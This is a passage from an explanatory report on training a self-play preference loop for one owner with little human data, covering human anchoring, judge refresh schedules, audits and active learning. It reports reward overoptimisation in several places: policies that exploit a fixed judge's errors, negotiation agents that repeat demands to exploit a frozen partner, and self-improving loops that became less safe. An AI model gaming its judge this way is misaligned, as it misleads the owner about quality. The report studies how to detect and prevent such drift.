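2. The solver tried each new question eight times. The challenger's reward was 1 − 2 × |s − 0.5|, where s is the solver's success rate, minus a penalty for repetition. A question that the solver got right half the time earned the most.
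3. A program pooled the new questions with the human ones and kept those of middling difficulty for the solver.
4. The solver trained on the mixture, with extra weight on the human questions. As in R-Zero, a majority vote supplied the answers to new questions.

In each of ten cycles, the challenger trained for five steps and the solver for ten. The researchers measured success by correct answers on nine standard tests, five in mathematics and four in general reasoning. They scored the tests themselves against answer keys, using GPT-4o to check whether the mathematical answers matched. The table gives average scores, including those of General-Reasoner, a model trained on the full human set.

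| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human examples | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human set | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human set | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, full human set | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model appears to do better with a twentieth of the human data (R-Few) than with all of it (General-Reasoner), but only because of AMC, a set of competition problems on which R-Few scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner 64.8. On the other eight tests, General-Reasoner was ahead by 0.1 points. AMC scores also vary a lot between laboratories. Yu and colleagues measured 62.8 for R-Zero on the 8-billion-parameter model, while *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a rival method, reported 70.0.

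Yu and colleagues also removed parts of R-Few one at a time, using the larger model and 5% of the human set:

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Few | 71.0 | 38.9 |
| Challenger does not train | 68.0 | 37.4 |
| No warm-up to teach the challenger its prompt format | 69.1 | 37.9 |
| No selection by difficulty | 69.1 | 38.1 |

The R-Few experiments did not include a version that lacked only the human examples. Since R-Few also changed the warm-up and the selection of questions, the examples may not account for the whole three-point gain over R-Zero. The comparison between the 1% and 5% versions is fairer because only the amount of human data changed. Five times as many examples added 1.6 points for the larger model and 0.8 for the smaller one.

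The human examples may have prevented more drift than the scores suggest. R-Zero's questions lost almost half their variety of wording in the first 50 training steps. Variety then seemed to recover, but mainly because the questions had become extremely long. With R-Few, length and variety stayed steady. Human examples from one field tended to help most in that field.

An owner writing 20 examples a day would need 116 days to produce even the smaller set. More importantly, these examples have right answers and record no preferences, so a model could not learn from eleven thousand exam questions which of two polite refusals its owner prefers.

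### Loops without human labels

SPICE replaces the human examples with 20,000 documents. One model acts as both the challenger, which reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in the text, and the solver, which has to answer without seeing the document. No human writes questions or labels answers, but the documents supply facts from outside the model.

On R-Few's nine tests, SPICE averaged 55.4 with the 8-billion-parameter model, which put it between the two versions of R-Few. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it averaged 51.4 and beat both versions. Yu and colleagues copied these scores from the SPICE paper instead of repeating the runs, so small differences mean little. R-Zero's average for the smaller model differs by 1.6 points between the two papers, about as much as R-Few gained from 1% of the human set.

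On the SPICE team's own set of eleven tests, the smaller model averaged 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without. One likely reason is that the documents supply correct answers, whereas R-Zero relies on a vote. Liu and colleagues report that the accuracy of R-Zero's voted answers fell from 79% to 63% during training. The model's strengths also depended on the choice of documents. Training on mathematical documents alone gave scores of 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning, while general documents gave 44.4 and 37.0.

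Li and colleagues' R-Diverse penalises repeated questions and uses no human examples or documents. On the eight tests that appear in both its paper and R-Few's, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with R-Diverse scored 2.0 points higher after five rounds than the team's own run of R-Zero. R-Few with 5% of the human set scored 2.3 points higher than its team's own run of R-Zero. The two teams trained and scored their models differently, but for problems with right answers, preventing repetition seems to help about as much as thousands of human examples.

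Such tests can miss other kinds of drift. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), models became less safe after training with R-Zero or with Absolute Zero, a similar loop for programming tasks. Adding an outside language model as a supervisor reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

### Half an hour of human driving

The smallest effective amount of human data was in a study of simulated driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by having copies of it share the road. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Policies trained this way drive well alongside their own copies, but may drive in ways people do not expect, such as squeezing through narrow gaps.

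To prevent this, the researchers trained an imitation model on recordings of human drivers and froze it. They then repeated the self-play with a penalty on the KL divergence between the imitation model and the policy. They tested each policy among replays of human traffic in 10,000 new scenarios and measured how often it crashed.

| Human driving used | Crashes the policy caused | All crashes | Trips completed safely |
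|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 97.6% |

Ten minutes of recordings gave mixed results, but 30 minutes reduced the policy's at-fault crashes by two-thirds. Further recordings helped only a little. Each policy also trained on about 63 years of simulated driving, roughly a million times as much as the 30 minutes of recordings.

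Half an hour of human driving was enough because the reward already defined a safe trip. The recordings only had to show which of the many safe ways to drive people actually use. Drivers in one country follow similar conventions, so half an hour from almost any driver would have been enough. A loop that writes essays for one owner has neither a reliable reward nor a standard that everybody shares. The replayed drivers could not react to the policy, which makes the test less realistic.

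### Spreading 2,000 preferences

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, came much closer to a self-play preference loop. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 labelled comparisons, 3.3% of the public UltraFeedback dataset. In each of three further rounds, the model wrote two answers to each new prompt, picked the better one and trained on its choices. The three rounds used about 58,000 new prompts in total.

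The model did not need a separate judge. It scored each answer by

β × log(probability under the current model / probability under the initial model)

where β is a constant. The winner was the answer whose probability had risen more, in proportion, since the start of training. If the 2,000 labels had made direct answers more likely, for example, the model would favour direct answers to new prompts too. To limit errors, the researchers gave less weight to the 10% of choices that seemed least certain.

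Success was measured by win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by a GPT-4 model. After three rounds, the length-corrected win rate was 15.4%, compared with 9.0% for training on the 2,000 labels alone. Zephyr, which was trained from the same base model on all the labels, scored 11.8%. It used a different training method, so its lower score does not show that training on 3.3% of the labels is better than training on all of them. Kim and colleagues also varied the number of labels, and the table gives the length-corrected win rates after two rounds.

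| Labels used | Trained on the labels alone | After two rounds of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (about 500) | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| 1.7% (about 1,000) | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 3.3% (2,000) | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| 10% (about 6,000) | 11.4% | 18.5% |

The result for 2,000 labels was slightly better after two rounds than after three, but this may be chance, since repeating the two-round experiment with other samples of 2,000 gave results between 13.8% and 16.4%. Without the length correction, the win rate rose from 7.7% to 21.1% over the three rounds, which suggests that a good part of the improvement came from longer answers. When the researchers started from a version of Mistral that already followed instructions and gave it no labelled comparisons, its length-corrected win rate still rose from 10.1% to 11.6%.

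Kim and colleagues describe the labels as human, but GPT-4 produced them, according to Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* (2026), which used the same dataset. The experiment may therefore contain no new human judgements. It is still informative if GPT-4 stands in for the owner. The loop extended 2,000 of GPT-4's choices to 58,000 prompts and moved the policy towards what a GPT-4 evaluator prefers. A person's choices would probably be less consistent than GPT-4's.

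### Five minutes of human steering

Prolific recruits people for research and sells the data they produce, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human input matters. In its experiment, an AI agent (Claude Opus 4.7) spent eight hours looking for a better way to train a small language model on UltraFeedback. The agent scored each attempt by how often the trained model agreed with labels it had not trained on. An untrained model scores 50% by definition. The agent briefly reached 50.8%, could not reproduce it, and finished at 49.2%.

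A researcher then asked the same AI model to review the attempts and suggest something new, which took about five minutes of the researcher's time. The AI proposed training a small add-on to the network instead of all its weights, and discarding comparisons in which the two answers had similar scores. These changes together raised agreement to 62.8%, and a larger add-on raised it to 64.8%.

On Prolific, 305 people made 1,507 comparisons between answers from the five models, without knowing which model had written which answer. Two models from the eight-hour search beat the untrained one in about 52% of comparisons, too close to 50% to count as a difference. The two steered models won 66% and 60%, give or take about eight points. Studies in this field rarely have people judge the result. The raters ranked the smaller add-on first overall, although the larger one had the higher automated score.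 In direct comparisons the two were practically tied.

This was a single run with one small model, and the researcher expressed no preference about any output. After about ten attempts, the agent had itself listed the add-on method as worth trying, but it never went back to it. A scripted reminder might have worked just as well, and Prolific suggests testing that. The experiment shows that a fresh look can help a stalled search, but it does not test whether people can supervise many model judgements by making a few of their own.

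### How much real data keeps retraining stable

Mathematical work on retraining focuses on the share of real data in each round, not the total amount. "Real" usually means data from outside the loop. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) considers a model repeatedly trained on a mixture of real data and its own outputs. The process is stable if the first model is close enough to the real data and the share of real data is large enough.

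The original proof covered only mixtures with more than two-thirds real data. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, extended it. If λ is the number of generated examples per real one, they require

λ < α / (2 × L × ε)

Here ε is the distance between the real data and the best model the network can represent. Near that model, α is how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the model moves away, and L is how much this sharpness varies between examples. If L × ε is 5% of α, the mixture can contain up to ten generated examples for each real one, or 91% generated data. Halving ε doubles the permitted ratio of generated to real examples. The model must also start close enough to the best one.

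That result assumes nobody selects among the outputs. In Ferbach and colleagues' main model, somebody sees K outputs and picks one, with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the selector's reward for that output. With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If K is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r) and rescales. After t rounds, the policy matches one from RLHF with a KL penalty of weight 1/t, so the penalty weakens with every round. The average of exp(r) keeps rising until all the surviving outputs have practically the same reward.

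For example, suppose a policy writes formal and informal answers equally often, and the selector mildly prefers informal ones, choosing them 73% of the time in pairs. With a very large K and no real data, informal answers make up 95% of the total after three rounds and eventually almost all of it. Mixing in real data that is half formal and half informal gives these long-run results:

| Real data in each round | Informal answers in the long run |
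|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% |

Real data preserves variety whether or not the selector's preferences match the owner's. The 50% mixture stops a biased judge's preferred answers from taking over, but it also leaves a third of answers formal when the owner is selecting and wants informal ones. The anchor data can bring the policy closer to the target only if it reflects the owner's preferences. Ferbach and colleagues' stability results also hold when the reference data comes from the initial model, so a loop can be stable without any new information from its owner.

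They also proved a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference data, provided λ is below 1/(K − 1):

KL distance ≤ −log(1 − λ × (K − 1))

With two outputs per choice and two real examples for every generated one, the limit is 0.69 nats. With five outputs per choice, the theorem applies only if generated examples make up less than 20% of the mixture.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on an image generator, using an automated classifier to select its outputs. When the classifier favoured aeroplanes, the generator came to produce almost nothing else. When it favoured images it could classify confidently, some kinds of object crowded out others, although selection was not based on the kind of object. When the training data included two real images for every generated one, the mix of objects stayed roughly even and the classifier's confidence still rose.

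Having two selectors may not preserve more variety than having one. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a developer who selects outputs for training and a public that then selects among the new model's outputs. If both have the same favourites, everything else disappears exponentially fast. If they have no favourites in common, only the developer's favourites can survive, and the public chooses among them. By analogy, when a judge filters every output before the owner sees any, the owner may end up choosing only among the judge's favourites.

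Selectors can also change their minds as they see more of a model's outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which the selector's preferences move towards whatever the model produces. Without reference data, an option with a large enough early lead takes over completely. Enough reference data makes the loop settle in the same place wherever it starts. The proof's threshold is extremely conservative, requiring more than 99.7% reference data at a moderate setting for how decisively people choose.

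In practice, much less can be enough. Wei and colleagues simulated a selector who initially wanted only aeroplanes, and tried to keep each of four other image classes above 8% of the output. When half the training data was drawn evenly from real images, those classes ended at 5.9% to 7.7%. When the researchers chose a mix of real images that favoured the four classes, making a third of the training data real was enough to keep them all above 8% after 20 rounds. Each result comes from a single run.

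A third of the data is still a lot for one person to supply. A round in that experiment used 5,000 images, so about 1,650 had to be real. An owner could reuse old examples to maintain that share, but this would add no information about what the owner wants. Real data also gives less protection when the selection works against people's preferences. In image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data failed to defend the model against deliberately harmful selection.

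## How often the judge needs new human judgements

Human judgements become less useful as training moves the policy away from the outputs that people compared. This is why Christiano and colleagues' policies performed poorly when all the labels came from the start of training. An owner therefore has to keep updating the judge with new human judgements, at intervals that depend on how far the policy has moved since the last update. A fixed schedule tracks this poorly, because on faster hardware the policy may move as far in a weekend as it previously did in a week.

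### Eight days or four

Suppose the policy moves 0.5 nats a day, and the judge stays reliable until the policy is 4 nats from the version whose outputs the owner last judged. Both figures are assumptions, although 4 nats is also where true reward peaked in the earlier worked example. Then

days until the next refresh = limit / speed = 4 / 0.5 = 8

If the loop runs twice as fast, the owner has to refresh the judge within four days. The table assumes 20 human judgements a day.

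| Policy's speed, in nats a day | Days until the limit | Human judgements by then | Human judgements per nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 320 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 160 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 40 | 10 |

A weekly refresh would be enough if the policy moved 0.5 nats a day, since it would move only 3.5 nats between refreshes. At 1 nat a day it would move 7 nats, well past the limit.

A faster loop also gets fewer of the owner's judgements per nat of movement. Refreshing the judge more often would not change this, because an owner who updates it every evening with that day's 20 choices still supplies only 20 a day. To raise the ratio, the owner has to judge more comparisons or slow the loop down. If the owner goes on holiday, the loop should pause at 4 nats until the owner returns.

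A program can measure the distance without the owner's help by keeping a copy of the policy from the last refresh and computing the current policy's KL distance from it. This is safer than multiplying a daily speed by the number of days, because the distance may not grow evenly. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that for small changes, KL distance grows with the square of the change. If a policy keeps moving steadily in one direction, 0.5 nats after one day becomes 2 nats after two days and 4.5 after three, so the owner would have less than three days instead of eight.

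The calculation also assumes that a refresh fully restores the judge, but 160 judgements may not be enough to do that. If each refresh closed only three-quarters of the gap, the judge would start each cycle as if the policy had already moved 1 nat. It would reach the limit after 3 more nats, so the interval would shrink from eight days to six.

### Language drift in self-play

Researchers were mixing human data into self-play before today's chatbots existed. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained two agents to divide a few books, hats and balls by exchanging messages in English. Each agent had private values for the items, and its score was the total value of the items it received. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised against each other to raise their scores. When both agents learned during this practice, their messages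 drifted away from human language. Their scores depended only on the deal, so they weren't rewarded for keeping to ordinary English.

To limit drift, Lewis and colleagues froze one agent and trained only the other, and they made one update on the human negotiations after every four self-play updates. Some drift remained. The trained agent's perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86, although part of the rise may reflect different bargaining tactics.

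The frozen partner had the same weakness as a fixed judge. Self-play raised the agent's average score against it from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10. Against people, the average fell from 4.7 to 4.3 because fewer negotiations ended in a deal (67.3%, down from 76.5%). The agents trained or programmed to maximise their score tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the frozen partner than on people, who often walked away. The supervised updates could not correct this because they reused the original negotiations. This anchor data kept the agent's English recognisable but contained no information about how people would react to its new tactics. To learn that, the researchers would have needed fresh human responses to the trained agent.

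Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested the order and schedule of supervised and self-play updates in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*. In one game, a speaker described an object in an artificial language and a listener tried to reconstruct the object. In the other, the speaker described a photograph in English and the listener had to pick it out from ten. In both games, agents did better when they learned from examples of the target language before self-play than when self-play came first.

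Results from a ten-word version of the first game suggest why. When agents began with self-play, they invented their own code. Later examples corrected only the words they covered, so two different words could end up with the same meaning. Agents that saw the examples first used self-play to work out sensible meanings for the words the examples had left out. By analogy, an owner should train the judge on some human choices before the loop starts, instead of correcting the judge afterwards.

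Self-play could also undo what the agents had learned from people. When Lowe and colleagues alternated self-play with training on human examples in the photograph game, the agents' English usually got worse after each round of self-play and better after the next round of human examples, but it improved overall. Agents that received all the human examples at the start and then only self-play did much worse than those that kept returning to human examples. The other schedules differed little, and Lowe and colleagues think their ranking may not hold elsewhere. These were small networks without general pretraining, so the experiment supports returning to human data repeatedly but doesn't show how often a modern loop should do so.

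### Weekly refreshes at Anthropic and Meta

By 2022, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, was updating its judges with new human comparisons about once a week. Bai and colleagues had found that the judges became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of comparisons between very good answers. In each round, crowdworkers compared answers from the best current policies. The researchers added these comparisons to the old ones, then trained new judges and new policies. Because training tends to make a policy's answers less varied, they collected answers from several versions of the policy.

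Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained only on the original data. The refreshed models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran another comparison with equal amounts of data. They present its results as support for the same conclusion.

Judging became harder as the answers improved. The final judge agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between answers from the early models, 70% of those between answers that an earlier judge had helped select, and 67% of those between answers from the refreshed policies. It had trained on all three kinds, so even a freshly updated judge may be less accurate on current outputs than on old ones.

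Meta also collected human comparisons in weekly batches for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), a judge's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it does not train on outputs from the newest policy. Meta therefore gathered comparisons of the latest version's answers before each new round of tuning. It set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test the judge.

These companies had far more human labour than a single owner has. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, which would take one person 194 years at 20 a day. The 1,000 test comparisons from a single batch would take 50 days. An owner with 160 new judgements might set aside 40 to estimate the judge's error rate. If that rate is 10%, the estimate would have a standard error of nearly five percentage points.

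Neither company's paper compares weekly refreshes with any other interval. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used two rounds of human feedback to train agents to build towers, and lists how best to interleave training with human interaction as a question for further research.

### What to keep from earlier rounds

A refresh can also cause a model to lose abilities. Meta trained the third version of its chat model only on answers from the second version, and the new model became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem, according to *Llama 2*, although the paper gives no figures for this.

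Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what to carry over from one round to the next. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. In each of four rounds, it compared the current policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, a much smaller judge learned from those comparisons, and the policy trained against the judge. The researchers varied three choices:

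| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for training the judge | Newest only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Everything worked best |
| Judge that scores the policy | Newest only, or a combination of all the judges so far | Little difference with small judges, though larger ones gained more from some combinations |
| Starting point for the policy | Original policy, last policy, or a blend | The original policy was the most robust |

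Pooling all the comparisons probably helped mainly because it gave the judge more data. When the researchers kept the total constant, a mixture of old and new comparisons did only slightly better than new ones alone. An owner with 160 new judgements should therefore add them to the old ones. After four refreshes the pool would hold 640 judgements, still fewer than Wolf and colleagues used in a single round.

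Choosing a starting policy is harder for a self-play loop, which normally continues from its last policy. In the experiment, policies trained this way overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Their average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the judge was still being trained on new comparisons. Blending the last policy with its own starting point gave steadier improvement, but could not repair the runs that had overoptimised most. An owner should therefore refresh the judge before quality starts to fall, and keep earlier policies in case the loop has to restart from one. Restarting discards the policy's progress but keeps the judge's training.

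Wolf and colleagues found that refreshing the judge reduced overoptimisation, but gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four whichever options they chose. This is further evidence that a refresh does not fully restore the judge.

Their results also show how uncertain the 4-nat limit is. With a judge from the first round, true reward collapsed only beyond about 200 nats, a distance that a policy moving 0.5 nats a day would take about 400 days to reach. These were small models trained by reinforcement learning, and distances are not comparable between training methods. An owner therefore cannot use a limit measured on another system, but can record the distance at which audits of their own loop begin to find more errors.

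### Varying how often a supervisor checks

*ANCHOR* tested the frequency of supervision directly, but its supervisor is a language model with 30 billion parameters. The supervisor reviews several stages of a self-improving loop, from the choice of task to the test results, and writes comments that are added to the loop's instructions for later steps. Frequency here means the probability that the supervisor reviews a given stage, not the time between refreshes, and the experiment varied it from zero to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

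Supervision at a frequency of 30–40% had nearly the same effect as reviewing everything, measured by an average of coding, mathematics and safety scores. This suggests that a supervisor need not check everything. But the lowest nonzero frequency tested was 10%, so the results don't show what happens at the owner's 0.2%.

Removing the supervisor's comments on test results lowered performance by an average of 14%, while removing comments on final answers lowered it by less than 2%. A loop that writes essays would not get the larger benefit, because it has no test results to review.

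### What regular human checks find

Companies that use automated judges in their products have begun to audit them regularly. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge at Netflix that checks short explanations of why a member might like a title. The system wrote hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, and people reviewed about 300 of them, a share similar to the owner's 0.2%. The sample included fixed shares of explanations that the judge had accepted at once, accepted after revision or rejected, and it favoured newer titles, where the researchers expected drift to appear first.

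At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority verdict counted as correct. The researchers scored both the judge and the individual raters against that verdict. An alert would go out if the judge scored more than two standard deviations below the average rater. Comparing the judge with raters allows for weeks when the explanations are hard for people too, but a single owner has no panel of raters for this comparison.

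The judge stayed within the limit throughout a five-week test, so no alert led to retuning. But the reviewers repeatedly found failures that did not show up in the agreement scores. Some explanations met every criterion but read oddly. Others compared two stand-up specials that were similar on the surface but came from very different cultural contexts. When such a pattern recurred, experts rewrote the guidelines and retuned the judge. An owner who only clicks on the better of two outputs would leave no record of such problems, so a short written comment could be valuable even when the judge's error rate looks stable.

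Five weeks without apparent problems at Netflix are weak evidence about self-play, because the writing model did not train on the judge's verdicts. It could only use the judge's reasons to revise a rejected explanation, up to three times. A policy in a preference loop is trained on those verdicts, so it has far more opportunity to exploit the judge's mistakes.

A judge can also be inaccurate after long use. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, audited a panel of judges that had been in production at Meta for over a year. They scored the panel by taking the share of real failures it caught and subtracting the share of good conversations it wrongly flagged, so a perfect judge would score 1 and random guessing would score 0. On failures caused by the agent's own limitations, the panel scored −0.022, although tests of its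 individual parts had looked acceptable.

After repeated audits and corrections, the score rose to 0.55. Guidelines, judges and reviewers' training all changed during this period, so the audits alone may not explain the improvement. Luo and Gao recommend remeasuring a judge's accuracy after any change to the product, its users' requests, the guidelines, the judge's instructions or the underlying model. These changes can suddenly make a judge unreliable before its next scheduled refresh.

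### Fixed schedules and triggers

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, compared updating a judge's instructions on a fixed schedule with updating them in response to its errors. The judge rated a stream of 500 chatbot replies from 1 to 5, and after each reply the system received the average human rating. The researchers abruptly changed the mix of ratings after the 214th reply. On the fixed schedule, the instructions came up for revision after replies 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. With a trigger, revision began whenever the judge's error over the latest 20 or 50 replies reached a threshold. The table gives the average error in rating points for two ways of revising the instructions.

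| When revision began | Revising the whole prompt | Revising only the scoring guide |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Latest 20 replies, threshold 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latest 20 replies, threshold 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Latest 50 replies, threshold 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Latest 50 replies, threshold 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Seven of the eight triggered versions matched or beat the schedule. The version that reacted fastest did best, although it revised the instructions more often. The test somewhat favoured triggers, because the researchers placed the change midway between two scheduled revisions and the gaps in the schedule widened over time. Each figure is the median of only three runs.

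Kleinkop and colleagues gave the system an immediate human rating for every reply. An owner who judges 20 comparisons a day has a much noisier signal. Suppose the judge normally errs in 10% of comparisons, and the owner orders a refresh whenever a day's sample of 20 contains four or more errors. The chance of a false alarm is 13% on any given day, and the chance of at least one in eight days is 68%. If the error rate doubles to 20%, a day's sample has only a 59% chance of triggering a refresh.

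Waiting for 160 judgements makes the test much more reliable. With an alarm at 24 errors, the test has about a 3% chance of a false alarm and about a 96% chance of detecting a doubled error rate. But collecting 160 judgements takes eight days, by which time the policy in the first example has moved 4 nats, so an error trigger alone would often come too late.

Distance is a better routine trigger for a refresh because a program can measure it every hour without taking the owner's time. Both harmful changes and improvements can increase the distance, so some refreshes will be unnecessary. The owner's audit can show whether the distance limit is too strict or too loose.

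A developer with plenty of human data can also detect overoptimisation between refreshes by comparing the scores of two judges. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a judge on each half, and trained the policy against only one of them. The two judges' scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the judge used for training began to score the policy higher than the other judge did. This check can't detect mistakes that both judges make. It also works poorly for an owner with 160 judgements, because each judge would learn from only 80.

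Distance also doesn't measure changes outside the policy. If the owner stops asking for emails and starts asking for legal letters, the judge may become unreliable even though the policy has not moved. The owner should therefore refresh the judge at the distance limit, or earlier if an audit finds more errors or the work changes. Audits at fixed dates are still useful when neither the policy nor the work seems to be changing, because the Meta panel ran for more than a year before anyone discovered that it was guessing.

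## Choosing which comparisons the owner should judge

An owner who refreshes the judge every eight days can judge 160 of the 80,000 comparisons made in that time. If a program picks them at random, the judge would have agreed with the owner on most of them. Active learning means choosing the questions whose answers should improve a model most. It can save the owner a lot of work, but it depends on estimating where the judge might be wrong.

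### Finding informative comparisons

Pessimistic scoring measures uncertainty by how much several judge models disagree, and the same measure can help choose which pairs to show the owner. A program picks the pairs with the most informative disagreement, the owner judges them, and all the judge models train on the owner's answers before the program picks again.

Suppose every judge gives answer A a 50% chance of winning. They agree that the pair is a toss-up, so the owner's choice would teach them little. On another pair, half the judges give A a 95% chance and half give it 5%. The average is again 50%, but the owner's choice will now show which half is probably right. The usual measure is

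information gain = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the individual predictions

The gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the agreed toss-up and 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits for the disputed pair. If the owner picks A, Bayes' rule raises the combined weight of the judges that favoured A from 50% to 95%.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that questions chosen only because they are informative can be hard for a person to answer. Choosing questions by information gain reduces this problem because the gain is higher when the person is likely to have a clear answer. The survey also warns that questions in a batch can be redundant. A day's 20 most informative pairs might all test the same point, so the program should also choose pairs that differ from one another.

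A program can also look for gaps in what the owner has already judged. Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, scores a pair by

Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ, where Σ = λI + the sum of ΔΔᵀ over all past comparisons

Here Δ is the difference between the two answers' embeddings, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant. For example, take the judge whose embedding measures only brevity, bluntness and humour. Its owner has made one choice, between two answers that differed by one unit of brevity and one of bluntness. With λ = 1, the scores for the next question are:

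| How the two new answers differ | Score |
|---|---|
| One is briefer and blunter, as before | 0.67 |
| One is briefer | 0.67 |
| One is funnier | 1.00 |
| One is briefer but less blunt | 2.00 |

The pair that sets brevity against bluntness, which the owner's earlier choice could not separate, scores highest. Jia trains an extra policy to write answers that score highly, so the system can create useful comparisons instead of waiting for them to turn up. But the score does not reflect whether the owner cares about a feature, and it cannot detect a gap in a feature the embedding leaves out.

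Gwern uses a language model to choose written questions. The model reads an essay or interview, drafts many questions, writes several possible answers to each, and picks the most interesting question. Gwern suggests measuring a question's value by how much the answer changes a written profile of the user. By the same logic, a comparison that could reverse the judge's verdict on 3,000 of the day's pairs is more valuable than one that could reverse three.

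### Correcting a learner's own mistakes

For the theory behind frequent check-ins, Gwern cites DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, designed it to train a policy that imitates an expert. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the expert's actions.
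2. The policy performs the task itself.
3. The expert gives the correct action for every situation the policy got into.
4. The program adds these corrections to all the earlier data and trains the next policy on everything.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in testing.

Without steps 2 to 4, errors can compound. Suppose a policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations an expert gets into, and each step of a task costs at most 1. One wrong action can lead to a situation that the expert's examples never covered, and the policy may then go wrong at every remaining step. There are T steps at which this can begin and up to T steps for it to continue, so the extra cost can reach

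T² × ε

DAgger makes ε small in the situations the policy itself gets into. The extra cost is then at most

u × T × ε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over afterwards. With T = 100, ε = 0.1% and u = 3, the limit falls from 10 to 0.3. A task twice as long has four times the limit without DAgger, but only twice the limit with it.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off the track. A human expert supplied the correct steering, and each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. A policy trained only on the expert's own laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were all similar and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In *Super Mario Bros.*, policies trained only on expert play often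 got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well in advance, so its play never showed how to get unstuck.

The gain is smaller when mistakes have less effect on what comes next. In a handwriting test, where the program's only feedback was its own guess at the previous letter, DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

These results, like the backflip researchers' findings, are a good reason for an owner to judge the policy's current outputs, but they do not show that a few judgements are enough. DAgger's expert labels every situation the policy reaches, and 15 laps of the racing game needed about 15,000 labels. An owner who supplied 20 a day would need 750 days to produce that many.

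The guarantee also requires that some policy of the kind being trained fit the expert's answers well across all the rounds. The training method must have "no regret", meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Mistakes must also be recoverable, because if one wrong action can spoil all the remaining steps, u may be as large as T, and the limit is no better than before.

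### Why the number of answers matters more than their share

Label-efficient prediction is the theory of learning from a limited number of answers. Suppose a judge has N candidate rules for deciding comparisons, such as "prefer the shorter response". It gives each rule a weight, decides each comparison using a rule drawn at random according to the weights, and lowers the weights of rules that disagree with the owner's answers. Its regret is how many more mistakes it makes than the best single rule.

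Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, established how low this regret can be when the number of questions is fixed. For m answers from the owner, the average regret per comparison is of the order of

√(ln N / m)

The table leaves out constant factors and assumes 1,000 candidate rules and 20 human judgements a day.

| Time | Human judgements | Average regret |
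|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 | 0.59 |
| 8 days | 160 | 0.21 |
| 1 year | 7,300 | 0.03 |
| 10 years | 73,000 | 0.01 |

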